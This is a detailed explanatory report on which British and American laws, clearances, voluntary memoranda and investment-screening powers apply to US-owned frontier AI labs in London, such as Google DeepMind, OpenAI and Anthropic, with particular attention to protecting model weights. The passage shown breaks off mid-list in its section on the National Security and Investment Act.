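# UK and US security jurisdiction over US-owned AI labs in London

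## US-owned AI labs in London and the links that give each government a claim

Several American companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, do part of their research in London. The largest of these operations, Google DeepMind, began as an independent British company, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, also have London offices and are expanding them.

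A US-owned lab is a developer of frontier AI whose ultimate parent company is American, whatever the nationality of the local subsidiary. Its London staff work under British law because they are in Britain. American law may also apply to their work through the parent company or the technology, and the parent has its own security rules. Whether a government can make such a lab protect its models from spies and thieves, or keep a particular researcher away from them, depends a good deal on facts such as who owns the lab and where its computers are.

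### Who does frontier research in London

Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the UK as a whole, according to a press report, City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. No other US-owned lab has nearly as many staff there.

OpenAI opened its London office in mid-2023 and announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. City AM reported that it had about 30 researchers there at the time. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. They had already contributed to the GPT-5.2 model and to Codex, the company's coding tool. Two months later, ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* put the London workforce at around 200, including customer support, marketing and sales staff. The new office, in King's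 Cross, should open in 2027 with room for more than 500 people.

The accounts of the British subsidiary, OpenAI UK Ltd, give another staff figure, an average of 110 over 2025, up from 55 the year before. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) explains that OpenAI UK carries out research, development and other services for its American parent, which repays the costs and adds a profit margin. The subsidiary's £293 million of revenue in 2025 was therefore in effect the parent paying for work done in London. Under arrangements of this kind the parent usually owns the results, which matters when a government later asks whose technology it is.

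Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more than 200 London employees in April 2026 and had taken a new office for up to 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. Pip White, who runs its business in the region, called London one of its most important research and commercial hubs outside the US, so the 200 presumably include a fair number of people who sell the models rather than build them. British officials had reportedly courted the company after its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*.

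Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the clear cases of US-owned labs doing frontier research in London. It is less clear whether other American companies do such research there. NDTV's *US AI Giants Like Anthropic And OpenAI Are Opening Offices In London* reports that Meta leases offices in the same part of London and that the coding company Cursor announced a London headquarters in 2026, but office space is poor evidence of frontier research. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, heads Microsoft's AI division, but that doesn't show what its London staff do.

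### DeepMind's passage into American ownership

Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. An early American investor, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, put in $1.85 million for a 25 per cent stake, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). The earliest filings at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, list a registered office in Cambridge, which moved in December 2010.

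Google paid £400 million (about $650 million) for DeepMind in January 2014, when Britain had no dedicated law for screening foreign investment. According to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014), Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and the investor Jaan Tallinn resigned as directors on 24 January, and three new directors joined the board the same day. Hassabis continued to run the research for another twelve years, but as an executive of a subsidiary. The directors, whom company law holds responsible for DeepMind Technologies Ltd, were now Google's appointees. CompTrack's company data page, *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists one of them, Kenneth Yi, an American who lives in the United States, as still a director in 2026.

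The ownership chain above the London company has changed at least once since 2015. In its accounts for that year, DeepMind named Google Ireland Holdings, an Irish company, as its direct owner and Alphabet Inc., the American group that also owns Google, as its ultimate parent. In August 2019 the group set up a new English company, DeepMind Holdings Ltd. According to Companies House, DeepMind Holdings replaced Alphabet on 4 November 2019 as the "person with significant control" of DeepMind Technologies, the register's term for whoever holds the votes or can appoint the directors. DeepMind Holdings also has a second subsidiary, DeepMind Labs Ltd.

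DeepMind's ultimate parent is still Alphabet, a Delaware corporation. DeepMind's current entry in the register could make it look British-controlled, because the register lists only the first British company up the ownership chain.

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its California research unit, in 2023, and researchers on two continents have since worked under the name "Google DeepMind". DeepMind Technologies Ltd is an English company with its own directors and accounts. A court or minister has to address an order to a legal person, so they need to know which company employs the staff or holds the computers, and they can't tell this from the lab's public name.

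### The leadership change of August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and the company abolished his post of chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president who reports directly to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet. He oversees frontier research, the development of Google's Gemini models and the Gemini app, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

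Kavukcuoglu works from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Reuters (2025) reported in June 2025 that he would leave London. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), an August 2026 Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, dates his move to 2026. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding effort, also moved to California. The same report says the moves brought many of the leaders behind Gemini together.

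How much this took from London is in dispute. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was shifting to Mountain View and the lab was losing some of its separateness. A Google spokesperson denied this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and the lab would keep its research autonomy. Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers and the office are still in London, but operational authority over Gemini went to someone in California, and a job title does not restore that authority. *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column in ThePrint, argues that Alphabet's £400 million bought it the right to run DeepMind as it pleases.

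The reshuffle changed very little in law, because the companies are still English companies with an American parent. It probably matters more in practice. A British official who wants a quick decision about access to a Gemini model could once ask a chief executive in London, but now has to rely on the chair to persuade executives in Mountain View.

### Model weights, and why a London researcher uses American ones

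Most of the security questions concern a model's weights. A neural network turns an input into an output by a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are good. Anyone with the finished weights, the model's code and suitable computers can run the model.

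Training a model, which means finding its weights, is expensive. The Straits Times reports that Google has pledged up to $205 billion in capital spending in 2026 to support its AI ambitions. That sum pays for far more than one model, but it indicates the scale. The trained model is a file. If it has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, it takes up one terabyte and fits on a disk from an ordinary electronics shop. A state that stole the file would have the result of the training without paying for it.

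The developer would lose control of a stolen model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone who runs a private copy. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, as City AM reported in April 2026, and Anthropic at first let only a small group of organisations use it. An intelligence service might want a stolen model to attack other countries' networks or to study how a rival's systems fail.

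Weights usually stay in the data centres where the chips are, which for American labs are mostly in the United States. Britain has had trouble catching up. OpenAI's Stargate UK project was to start with 8,000 Nvidia processors and perhaps grow to 30,000, but OpenAI paused it in April 2026 over regulation and energy costs, according to ITPro. A researcher in King's Cross therefore tends to work by remote connection, typing commands that machines in the United States carry out.

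An employee in London who connects to a model in the US may only be able to send it questions and read its answers. Wider permissions would let her retrain it or examine its internal workings while it runs, and still wider ones could let her copy its weights to a machine in Britain. The parent company's group-wide access system usually determines which permissions she has. Even if the weights are never sent to Britain, source code and technical documents may well appear on her screen, and a technology-transfer law can treat that as a separate transfer.

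Companies also keep copies of some models in Britain, for instance to give British customers faster service or to keep those customers' data in the country.

### Five links, in one example

LondonCo Ltd is an invented English company with a structure close to that of the real labs. Its only shareholder is a Delaware corporation, which trained a frontier model in the United States. The weights are in an American data centre, and a complete copy is in a British one. LondonCo employs a British citizen, an American citizen and a Chinese citizen as researchers at an office in King's Cross. Each has only one nationality, and neither the British nor the Chinese researcher has the right to live permanently in the United States.

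A government can rest a claim over LondonCo's work on any of five links.

*The place where the work is done* is the oldest and least disputed ground for jurisdiction. Britain can regulate what all three researchers do at their desks, whatever their nationality, and it can regulate the British copy of the weights. In April 2026, for example, Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon on classified use of Gemini, and a group of DeepMind's London staff responded by seeking to unionise. Nolan reports that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Although the contract was American, the labour dispute went to a British body because the staff work in Britain. The work can also be split between the two countries. When a LondonCo researcher retrains the model by remote connection, the typing happens in London and the computation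 happens in America, so both governments can say that part of the act took place on their soil.

*Where the employer is incorporated.* States treat a company as a national of the country where it is registered, and the International Court of Justice followed this approach in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). LondonCo is therefore British, and Parliament can legislate for its conduct at home and abroad. Incorporation gives the United States a claim over the parent but not over LondonCo.

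Ownership gives the US government a claim over LondonCo because it can give orders to the parent, which appoints LondonCo's directors. It is much more contentious whether US law can bind LondonCo directly, on the theory that a US-owned company should be treated as American. Some US statutes cover foreign subsidiaries and others cover only the parent, so whether LondonCo is bound depends on the wording of each statute.

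*Where the technology originated.* The United States can claim continuing jurisdiction over the British copy of the weights because the model came from America. The claim attaches to the weights themselves, so it persists when they change hands, even if the building, the company and the user are all British. Other governments have often resented such claims. Origin is also harder to establish for an AI model than for a jet engine part, because research teams work across borders. London staff contributed to GPT-5.2, for example. The origin of a jointly built model might be decided by where it was trained or by who owns the intellectual property.

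*The worker's nationality.* An American researcher living in London remains subject to some US laws. Britain and China have similar claims over their own citizens, so employing a Chinese researcher gives a third government a claim. Nationality also matters when a state restricts what foreigners can see. US restrictions of this kind can apply to British and Chinese researchers in London, even if they have never lived in the United States.

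### The power to make a rule and the power to enforce it

A link of this kind supports a claim to make rules, but enforcing them is a separate matter. The classic case on the difference is that of the *Lotus*, a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, and France objected that Turkish criminal law did not extend to a French ship at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey in 1927. It held that states had wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory, but could not exercise power inside another state's territory without a rule that permitted it. Turkey could therefore try the officer because he was in Turkey, but could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

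Lawyers have since narrowed the first half of that ruling, and most now expect a state to have a genuine connection to conduct abroad before legislating for it. The second half still stands, so American agents cannot enter LondonCo's office and inspect its servers without British consent or a British court order, even if the US has a strong claim to the weights.

US officials may not need to go to Britain, however. The US government can fine the parent, prosecute its executives or refuse it permissions that it needs, and a parent under that sort of pressure can switch off LondonCo's remote access from California in minutes. This would lock out the three researchers without any American official exercising power in Britain. Britain has no equivalent power over the American data centre. It can search the London office, seize the British copy and penalise LondonCo or its staff, but to get anything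 done to the weights in the United States, it has to work through a subsidiary that may not have permission to do it.

American rules also affect individual researchers differently. If the Chinese researcher breaks one, he would lose his access and perhaps his job, but the US could do little else to him immediately, and he may never set foot in the country. If the American researcher breaks the same rule, US prosecutors can wait until she returns, since she has a passport to renew and probably family to visit there.

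## UK security advice, clearances and memoranda: what a lab accepts by choice or by contract

Parliament could regulate almost everything US-owned labs do in their London offices, but most of the British government's security dealings with them rest on advice they can ignore and memoranda they can withdraw from. The main exception is classified government contracts. A lab that signs one accepts duties the government can enforce, including state vetting of some of its staff.

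### What NPSA, NCSC and AISI offer, and whether they can insist

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the part of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that advises organisations on physical and personnel security. A London lab might ask it how to control visitors to a research floor, or how to detect an employee who has started working for a foreign state. NPSA gives most of its advice through campaigns and online guidance, but it also meets companies in person. Its programmes include one for start-ups and one for universities, according to MI5's *Protective security*. Google DeepMind is neither, so it presumably relies more on direct contact with NPSA's advisers.

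NPSA shares MI5's legal basis, section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989*, and has no Act of its own. MI5's functions under that section include protecting national security against espionage and sabotage, and safeguarding the country's economic well-being against threats from people abroad. A foreign state's theft of model weights could come under either. But these functions only set out what MI5 is for. MI5 would need an express power to order a private company to change its locks or move a researcher off a project, and section 1 contains none.

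The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does similar work for computer systems. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its *What we do* lists guidance, tools and help after a cyberattack among its services. Section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, *The Government Communications Headquarters*, allows GCHQ to give "advice and assistance" on protecting information to the armed forces and government, and to other organisations where it thinks this appropriate. The recipients can be in Britain or elsewhere, so the NCSC can advise both the subsidiary in London and Alphabet's security team in California, which is useful because the parent usually runs the access system. The section gives GCHQ no power to make either of them follow the advice.

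The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before their release, to assess risks such as how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to AISI's *About* page. The government created it through a policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), not an Act of Parliament. The paper describes the institute as "not a regulator". AISI is not responsible for decisions to release models, and companies share information with it voluntarily. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said that its work "won't change", according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

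AISI's founding paper mentions insecure model weights as something its evaluations might cover. A lab could therefore invite AISI to test how well its weights are protected, but AISI couldn't require the test.

None of the three bodies can compel a private company to act. A binding instruction would have to come from a minister or a regulator under some other law. Labs may still have good reasons to listen to the bodies' advice, since NPSA and NCSC can draw on intelligence about hostile states that a company could not easily get elsewhere.

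### How a classified contract brings in clearance and vetting

The UK sorts government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. A company needs Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X, before it can hold anything at SECRET or above on its own premises. Each clearance covers a single site, so a company with two offices may need two. The main public account of the system is the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024). Other departments accredit their own suppliers against the same government-wide standard.

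The process runs roughly as follows.

1. A contracting authority sponsors the site, because a company cannot apply for clearance itself. The sponsor is usually a government department. It can also be NATO, a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain, or a company that already has clearance and wants to subcontract. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, starts sponsorship once it has chosen a supplier whose site lacks clearance.
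2. The ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre checks the company and its directors, and one of its advisers reviews the site. The company pays for whatever new doors, alarms or systems it needs. It does not get the contract until the site has passed.
3. The company names a board member who is responsible for security, a facility security controller who manages it from day to day, and a personnel security controller who puts staff forward for vetting. One employee can hold both controller posts.
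4. The contracting authority writes a security aspects letter, which defines the parts of the contract that are secret, and the company confirms in writing that it will comply. The company's special obligations take legal effect only with this written notice. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, it is also the instrument on which a prosecution under the Official Secrets Act would rest.
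5. The contracting authority, together with the personnel security controller, settles which employees need national security vetting and at what level.
6. Officials come back to inspect the site every two years, or every year if it holds TOP SECRET material.

A supplier that breaks the rules can lose the contract and its clearance, pay contractual penalties and, in serious cases, face prosecution. A lab can't avoid the clearance process by working as a subcontractor to a larger defence company. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified MOD Programmes* (2026) bars suppliers from passing SECRET material to any subcontractor site that lacks full clearance.

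Ordinary government work doesn't trigger any of this. Anthropic has announced, for example, that DSIT chose it to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, and that the assistant will start by helping people find jobs and training. A contract at OFFICIAL level carries lighter security conditions and needs no cleared site.

Through the foreign-government route, an American customer could bring British vetting into an American-owned lab. If the Pentagon wanted some of its classified work with Gemini done in London, for example, it could ask the British government to clear the site. Outsiders would probably not find out, because the ministry treats a company's clearance as sensitive and allows a supplier to disclose it only to UK officials and other cleared suppliers. It is therefore hard to tell from public sources whether Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic has a cleared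 site in London.

### What foreign ownership adds

A company with an American parent can still get security clearance. It must be on the Companies House register, as DeepMind Technologies Ltd is. At least half of its directors, or half of a separate UK management board, must be British nationals living in Britain, and dual nationals count. If exactly half are, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry can ask for a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold particularly large quantities of classified material. DeepMind Technologies could keep an American director such as Kenneth Yi if enough of the others met the nationality and residence requirements.

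The half-British rule applies to British-owned suppliers too. With a foreign-owned supplier, officials also consider whether the owner could use its position against British interests. The ministry considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that may be contrary to UK national security. Alphabet can direct DeepMind's affairs, so the question would be whether it could do so in a way that may be contrary to UK national security. Officials look at any evidence of espionage against Britain, any record of unauthorised technology transfer, the sensitivity of the material and the extent of the foreign control. An American company would presumably satisfy them more easily than one from a hostile state.

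Owning the supplier does not entitle the parent to see its secret work. The supplier may share information from the contract only with people who have the right clearance, need to know it and are authorised to work on it. Koray Kavukcuoglu could therefore run Gemini from Mountain View and have no access to a classified Gemini project in London. The supplier must also tell the ministry if someone who is not British, or who holds dual nationality, takes a post with influence over who staffs the classified work. It must report any foreign purchase that would take a shareholding to 5 per cent or more, in advance if possible.

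The board member responsible for security, the facility security controller and the personnel security controller must all be British nationals, though they can be dual nationals. The ministry has no general rule that researchers on a contract must be British, but particular contracts may well restrict some material to UK nationals.

### Why clearance leaves the commercial weights alone

The clearance system exists to protect the government's property. Departments own the classified material they give to a supplier and any that the supplier produces under the contract.

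Suppose the Ministry of Defence gives LondonCo secret data, which LondonCo uses to retrain a copy of its parent's model on an isolated machine in King's Cross. The retrained weights would presumably count as classified, and the ministry could control where they are and who has access to them. The original model, which never contained the ministry's data, would still run in an American data centre, and the same researchers could return to it under the parent's ordinary rules. Once the contract ends and LondonCo no longer needs the classified copy, the contracting authority must ensure that it is removed or securely destroyed.

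The rest of the lab might benefit a little, because stronger doors and a trained security controller help protect everything in the same building. The ministry points out that suppliers can use the same controls for their own technology, but leaves that choice to them.

### The Google DeepMind memorandum, clause by clause

The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and these do concern the commercial models. The most detailed is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025).

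The introduction records a "shared intent" to work together and Google DeepMind's support for the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between the two governments.

Section 1, on public services, is cautiously worded. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to government departments and will "explore" a version of Gemini for them. It will also try to develop a version that follows England's national curriculum.

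The commitments in Section 2, on science, are firmer. British researchers will get priority access to several of Google DeepMind's scientific tools, including AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext. The two sides will also support automated laboratories in Britain and identify which scientific datasets to prepare for AI.

Section 3 covers security, mostly in the sense of the dangers that a model could create for other people. Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, do joint research with it, and exchange more technical information, including on signs that AI progress is accelerating and on new security risks. Google DeepMind will also work with the government on using AI to defend the country's networks. The section does not define priority access or specify how many days before release it would begin, or whether AISI can examine a model's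 internal workings or only send it questions. It contains nothing on how Google must guard its weights, which staff it should vet or who may enter the London office.

The parties to the general terms are the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, which the document calls "Google DeepMind". DeepMind Technologies Ltd, the English company, is not a party. This may be the right choice for access to models, since executives in Mountain View now control Gemini, but it means the English company has made no commitment, even a voluntary one.

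The memorandum lasts for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", so ministers can't sue if Google withholds a model. It doesn't affect any binding agreements or create financial commitments, and taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it bids for government contracts. Demis Hassabis signed it as chief executive, but Google LLC remains the party whoever runs the lab.

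### How the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda compare

The memorandum with Anthropic was signed first, in February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue Anthropic's research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They also intend to explore ways of securing the supply chain for advanced AI, which might in principle include weights and data centres, but the memorandum gives no further detail.

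The security terms in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) are even looser. OpenAI and the government will collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The section on infrastructure is just as tentative, and it contained no commitment that ministers could enforce when OpenAI paused Stargate UK.

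| Memorandum | Company party | Security terms | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February 2025 | Anthropic (no legal entity or address given) | Continued research with AISI; securing the AI supply chain as an area to explore | Voluntary, not legally binding; no end date |
| DSIT, July 2025 | OpenAI (no legal entity or address given) | Collaboration on security risks; possible information-sharing programme with AISI | Voluntary, not legally binding; no end date |
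| DSIT, December 2025 | Google LLC, California | Priority access to frontier models for AISI; wider information exchange; joint research | Voluntary, not legally binding; 36 months |

Only the Google memorandum includes a commitment to give AISI access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI access, so the wording of a memorandum is a poor guide to what a company will do. None of the three memoranda covers staff vetting or how the company must protect its model weights.

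### Whether voluntary arrangements are good enough

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to AISI's testing of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A regulator that relied on formal demands might have spent those six days negotiating with lawyers. Companies also seem willing to act on what AISI tells them, and might be less open if they expected a fine. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, said companies try to fix the problems and then report back.

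In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain and the United States were the only countries with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

The arrangement's vulnerability became clear the following month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. The report, summarised in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, relied on two anonymous sources. AISI wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked about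 it, Narayan said that a country that relied on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If AISI did lose access more widely, it regained it fairly quickly. But ministers had to spend weeks negotiating with Washington and the labs, because the memoranda gave them no right of access to the models.

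The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). These powers would work quite well on a company that changed its mind about cooperating, but much less well if the US government forbade access, because the London subsidiary may be unable to hand over a model that its parent has locked. The regulator could threaten to keep the model off the British market, but this would put little pressure on a White House that wanted to keep the model in the United States.

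So far, ministers have not chosen to compel AI labs. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

AISI's record is also weak evidence about protective security, meaning the measures that guard people, premises and information. It shows that labs will let officials attack their models, but letting officials influence whom they hire goes further. A lab has its own reasons to guard its weights and will probably take much of NPSA's advice. It may not follow advice that is expensive or would mean losing a talented researcher, and the final decision is the lab's.

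### Which of LondonCo's researchers could Britain vet?

LondonCo's British, American and Chinese researchers all work on the parent's commercial model, and that work alone does not allow British officials to insist on vetting any of them. NPSA could recommend background checks, and LondonCo could run its own. But LondonCo could not simply order national security vetting for a commercial team, because a contracting authority has to confirm which employees need it.

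But if LondonCo wins a contract that involves SECRET material, the contracting authority could insist on vetting any of the three before they see it. It could do so even if they read the material only at the ministry's offices, in which case LondonCo's site would need no clearance.

The British researcher is the simplest case, and the only one of the three who could serve as a security controller. The American might also be allowed to work on the contract. The Industry Security Assurance Centre can check a foreign citizen's security status with their government, so an existing US clearance would probably help her, unless the contract limited the material to UK nationals. A contracting authority would very likely keep the Chinese researcher off the contract.

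A researcher who refused or failed vetting would be barred only from the classified work. The Chinese researcher could keep working at the lab and using the commercial model, and even the copy of its weights held in Britain, for as long as he had permission in the parent's access system.

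## UK powers over takeovers and over sending model weights abroad

British ministers have two sets of binding powers that they can use without a contract or a lab's consent. They can block an acquisition or attach conditions to it, and they can forbid companies to send certain technology abroad without a licence. Parliament wrote neither set with model weights in mind. The takeover powers could probably cover weights, but only when there is an acquisition, and the export powers mostly do not cover them.

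### What counts as a trigger event

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSI Act), in force since January 2022, lets ministers review a "trigger event" that may put national security at risk. A trigger event happens when a person gains control of an entity, such as a company, or of an asset. The Act makes no exception for British buyers or buyers from allied countries.

A buyer gains control of a company when its share of the stock or votes rises above 25 or 50 per cent, or reaches 75 per cent. It also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block a class of resolutions, or becomes able to influence the company's policy "materially". Material influence can come with a much smaller stake, for instance if the buyer also gets a seat on the board.

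A foreign company counts as an entity if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to British customers, so the American parent companies presumably qualify, as well as their London subsidiaries. In principle, ministers could therefore review one Californian company's purchase of another. But the government has indicated that it will concentrate on entities and assets based in the UK, according to the law firm Dechert's guide to investment screening, *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

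Assets include land, movable property, and "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value. The Act gives source code, algorithms, databases, software and trade secrets as examples of the last kind. It doesn't mention model weights, but the list is only illustrative, and weights are so expensive to compute that they are surely information with economic value. The weights must also be used in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there.

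A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. A licence can be enough, even without a purchase.

Ministers can't use the NSI Act just because they think a lab guards its weights badly. They have to wait for a trigger event, or for plans that would lead to one.

### Which AI deals a buyer must notify

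A buyer must get approval in advance if the target does certain kinds of work in the UK. Regulations made in 2021 list 17 sensitive areas, including artificial intelligence. The AI area currently covers only entities that research, develop or produce AI for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security.

A frontier lab in London would probably meet this definition. Google DeepMind works on robotics, for example, and Anthropic's Mythos model finds software vulnerabilities. But the definition depends on what the AI is for, so a lab that trained a very capable model for some other purpose could argue that it wasn't covered.

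A buyer must notify the government if it crosses the share or voting thresholds or gains enough votes to decide a resolution. It doesn't have to notify if it gains only material influence below those levels, or if it buys assets. Parties to those deals can notify voluntarily, and many would if they feared that ministers might intervene later. If a buyer completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, the acquisition is void and the buyer commits an offence.

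In July 2025, ministers began a consultation on redrawing the AI area. They proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI and to include more companies that create or improve AI systems. Some respondents said the draft would still catch routine, low-risk business. In its response of 12 March 2026, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promised to limit the main condition to entities that "create or modify the AI systems themselves". It also said it would reconsider which kinds of AI testing to include, after respondents suggested confining this part to sensitive work such as safety testing of frontier models.

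A London research lab would fit the new definition far better than the old one, because it creates and modifies models. But the change needs secondary legislation, which ministers said they would bring to Parliament later in 2026. The law firm Macfarlanes warned in *What's Caught And What's Not?* (2026) that the precise timing was uncertain. The 2021 definition applies until the new regulations take effect.

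Two of the other changes could matter to labs. The revised rules would cover all data centres that a third party operates, so the sale of the British data centre that holds LondonCo's copy of the weights would need approval, even if LondonCo's ownership did not change. The rules would also update the entry for critical government suppliers to refer to Facility Security Clearance, so a lab with a cleared site could fall under it whatever its AI was for.

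### From call-in to final order

Once officials accept a notification, ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. They can also call in a deal that nobody notified. In either case, they need only reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened, is under way or is planned, and that it may create a risk to national security.

The assessment lasts up to 30 working days, and ministers can extend it by another 45 if they reasonably believe there is a risk. Ministers and the buyer can then agree to extend it further. If ministers formally demand information or call a witness, the time until they get an answer or the deadline for it passes doesn't count towards the limit.

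Officials use most of the first period before calling in a deal. In the year covered by the 2026 annual report, they took an average of 29 working days to call in a deal after accepting a mandatory notification, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). Deals that they called in and then cleared took another 24 working days on average. However, 95.6 per cent of notified deals were cleared without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026).

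During the assessment, ministers can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would prejudice the outcome. For example, if a buyer had agreed to license LondonCo's weights, an interim order could bar LondonCo from sending them until ministers had decided.

A final order needs a higher standard of proof than a call-in. Ministers must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the trigger event has created a risk or would create one, and the order must be necessary and proportionate. The NSI Act then lets ministers require people "to do, or not to do, particular things", and appoint someone to supervise them. Ministers could block a purchase of LondonCo, unwind it, or allow it on condition that LondonCo kept certain weights in Britain, restricted who could copy them and let an outsider audit its security.

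Ministers could use such conditions to force a US-owned lab to adopt protective security that officials can otherwise only recommend. But the conditions must address a risk created by the deal. If LondonCo's locks were just as bad before the sale, and the new owner doesn't make theft of the weights more likely, ministers would struggle to justify ordering the company to replace the locks.

### Penalties and reach abroad

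Breaking an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Ministers can instead give a business a civil penalty of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher. They can add a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1 per cent of turnover while the breach continues.

Turnover means worldwide turnover, including that of any business the offender owns or controls, so the maximum penalty depends on which company broke the order. For OpenAI's British subsidiary, 5 per cent of 2025 revenue would be about £14.7 million, while the limit for the American parent would be 5 per cent of the whole group's revenue.

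An order can govern conduct outside the UK, but only by British nationals, people ordinarily resident in the UK, bodies incorporated there, or anyone who carries on business there. LondonCo is an English company, so ministers can tell it what to do with weights in any country. An order could also cover its Delaware parent if the parent itself carried on business in the UK, but the parent might argue that it only owned a company that did. That argument would probably be harder for Google LLC, which signed a memorandum with the government in its own name, than for a pure holding company.

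The Act also lets ministers seek an injunction against a person abroad. A British court could grant one against a company in California, but enforcing it there would require an American court.

### Why the 2014 sale is safe and what ministers could review now

Ministers can't use the NSI Act to reopen Google's purchase of DeepMind. Section 62 excludes anything that took place before 12 November 2020, and Google bought DeepMind nearly seven years before that date. The Act also doesn't cover the change in November 2019 that placed DeepMind Holdings above the London company. British merger law did allow ministers to intervene on national security grounds in 2014, but the deadline for using that power on the DeepMind sale passed long ago.

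Ministers can generally call in a trigger event that happened since November 2020 within six months of becoming aware of it, and no more than five years after it happened. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was required to notify the government and didn't. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023 could have been a trigger event only if a company in the group acquired shares or assets as part of it, because merging two research teams under one name is not enough.

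The leadership change of August 2026 wasn't a trigger event either, because Koray Kavukcuoglu's new job gave him a great deal of practical authority over Gemini but no right or interest in DeepMind. If an American parent moves control of a London lab's work to California purely through appointments and reporting lines, ministers cannot review the move under the Act.

Some other events at a US-owned lab would be open to review:

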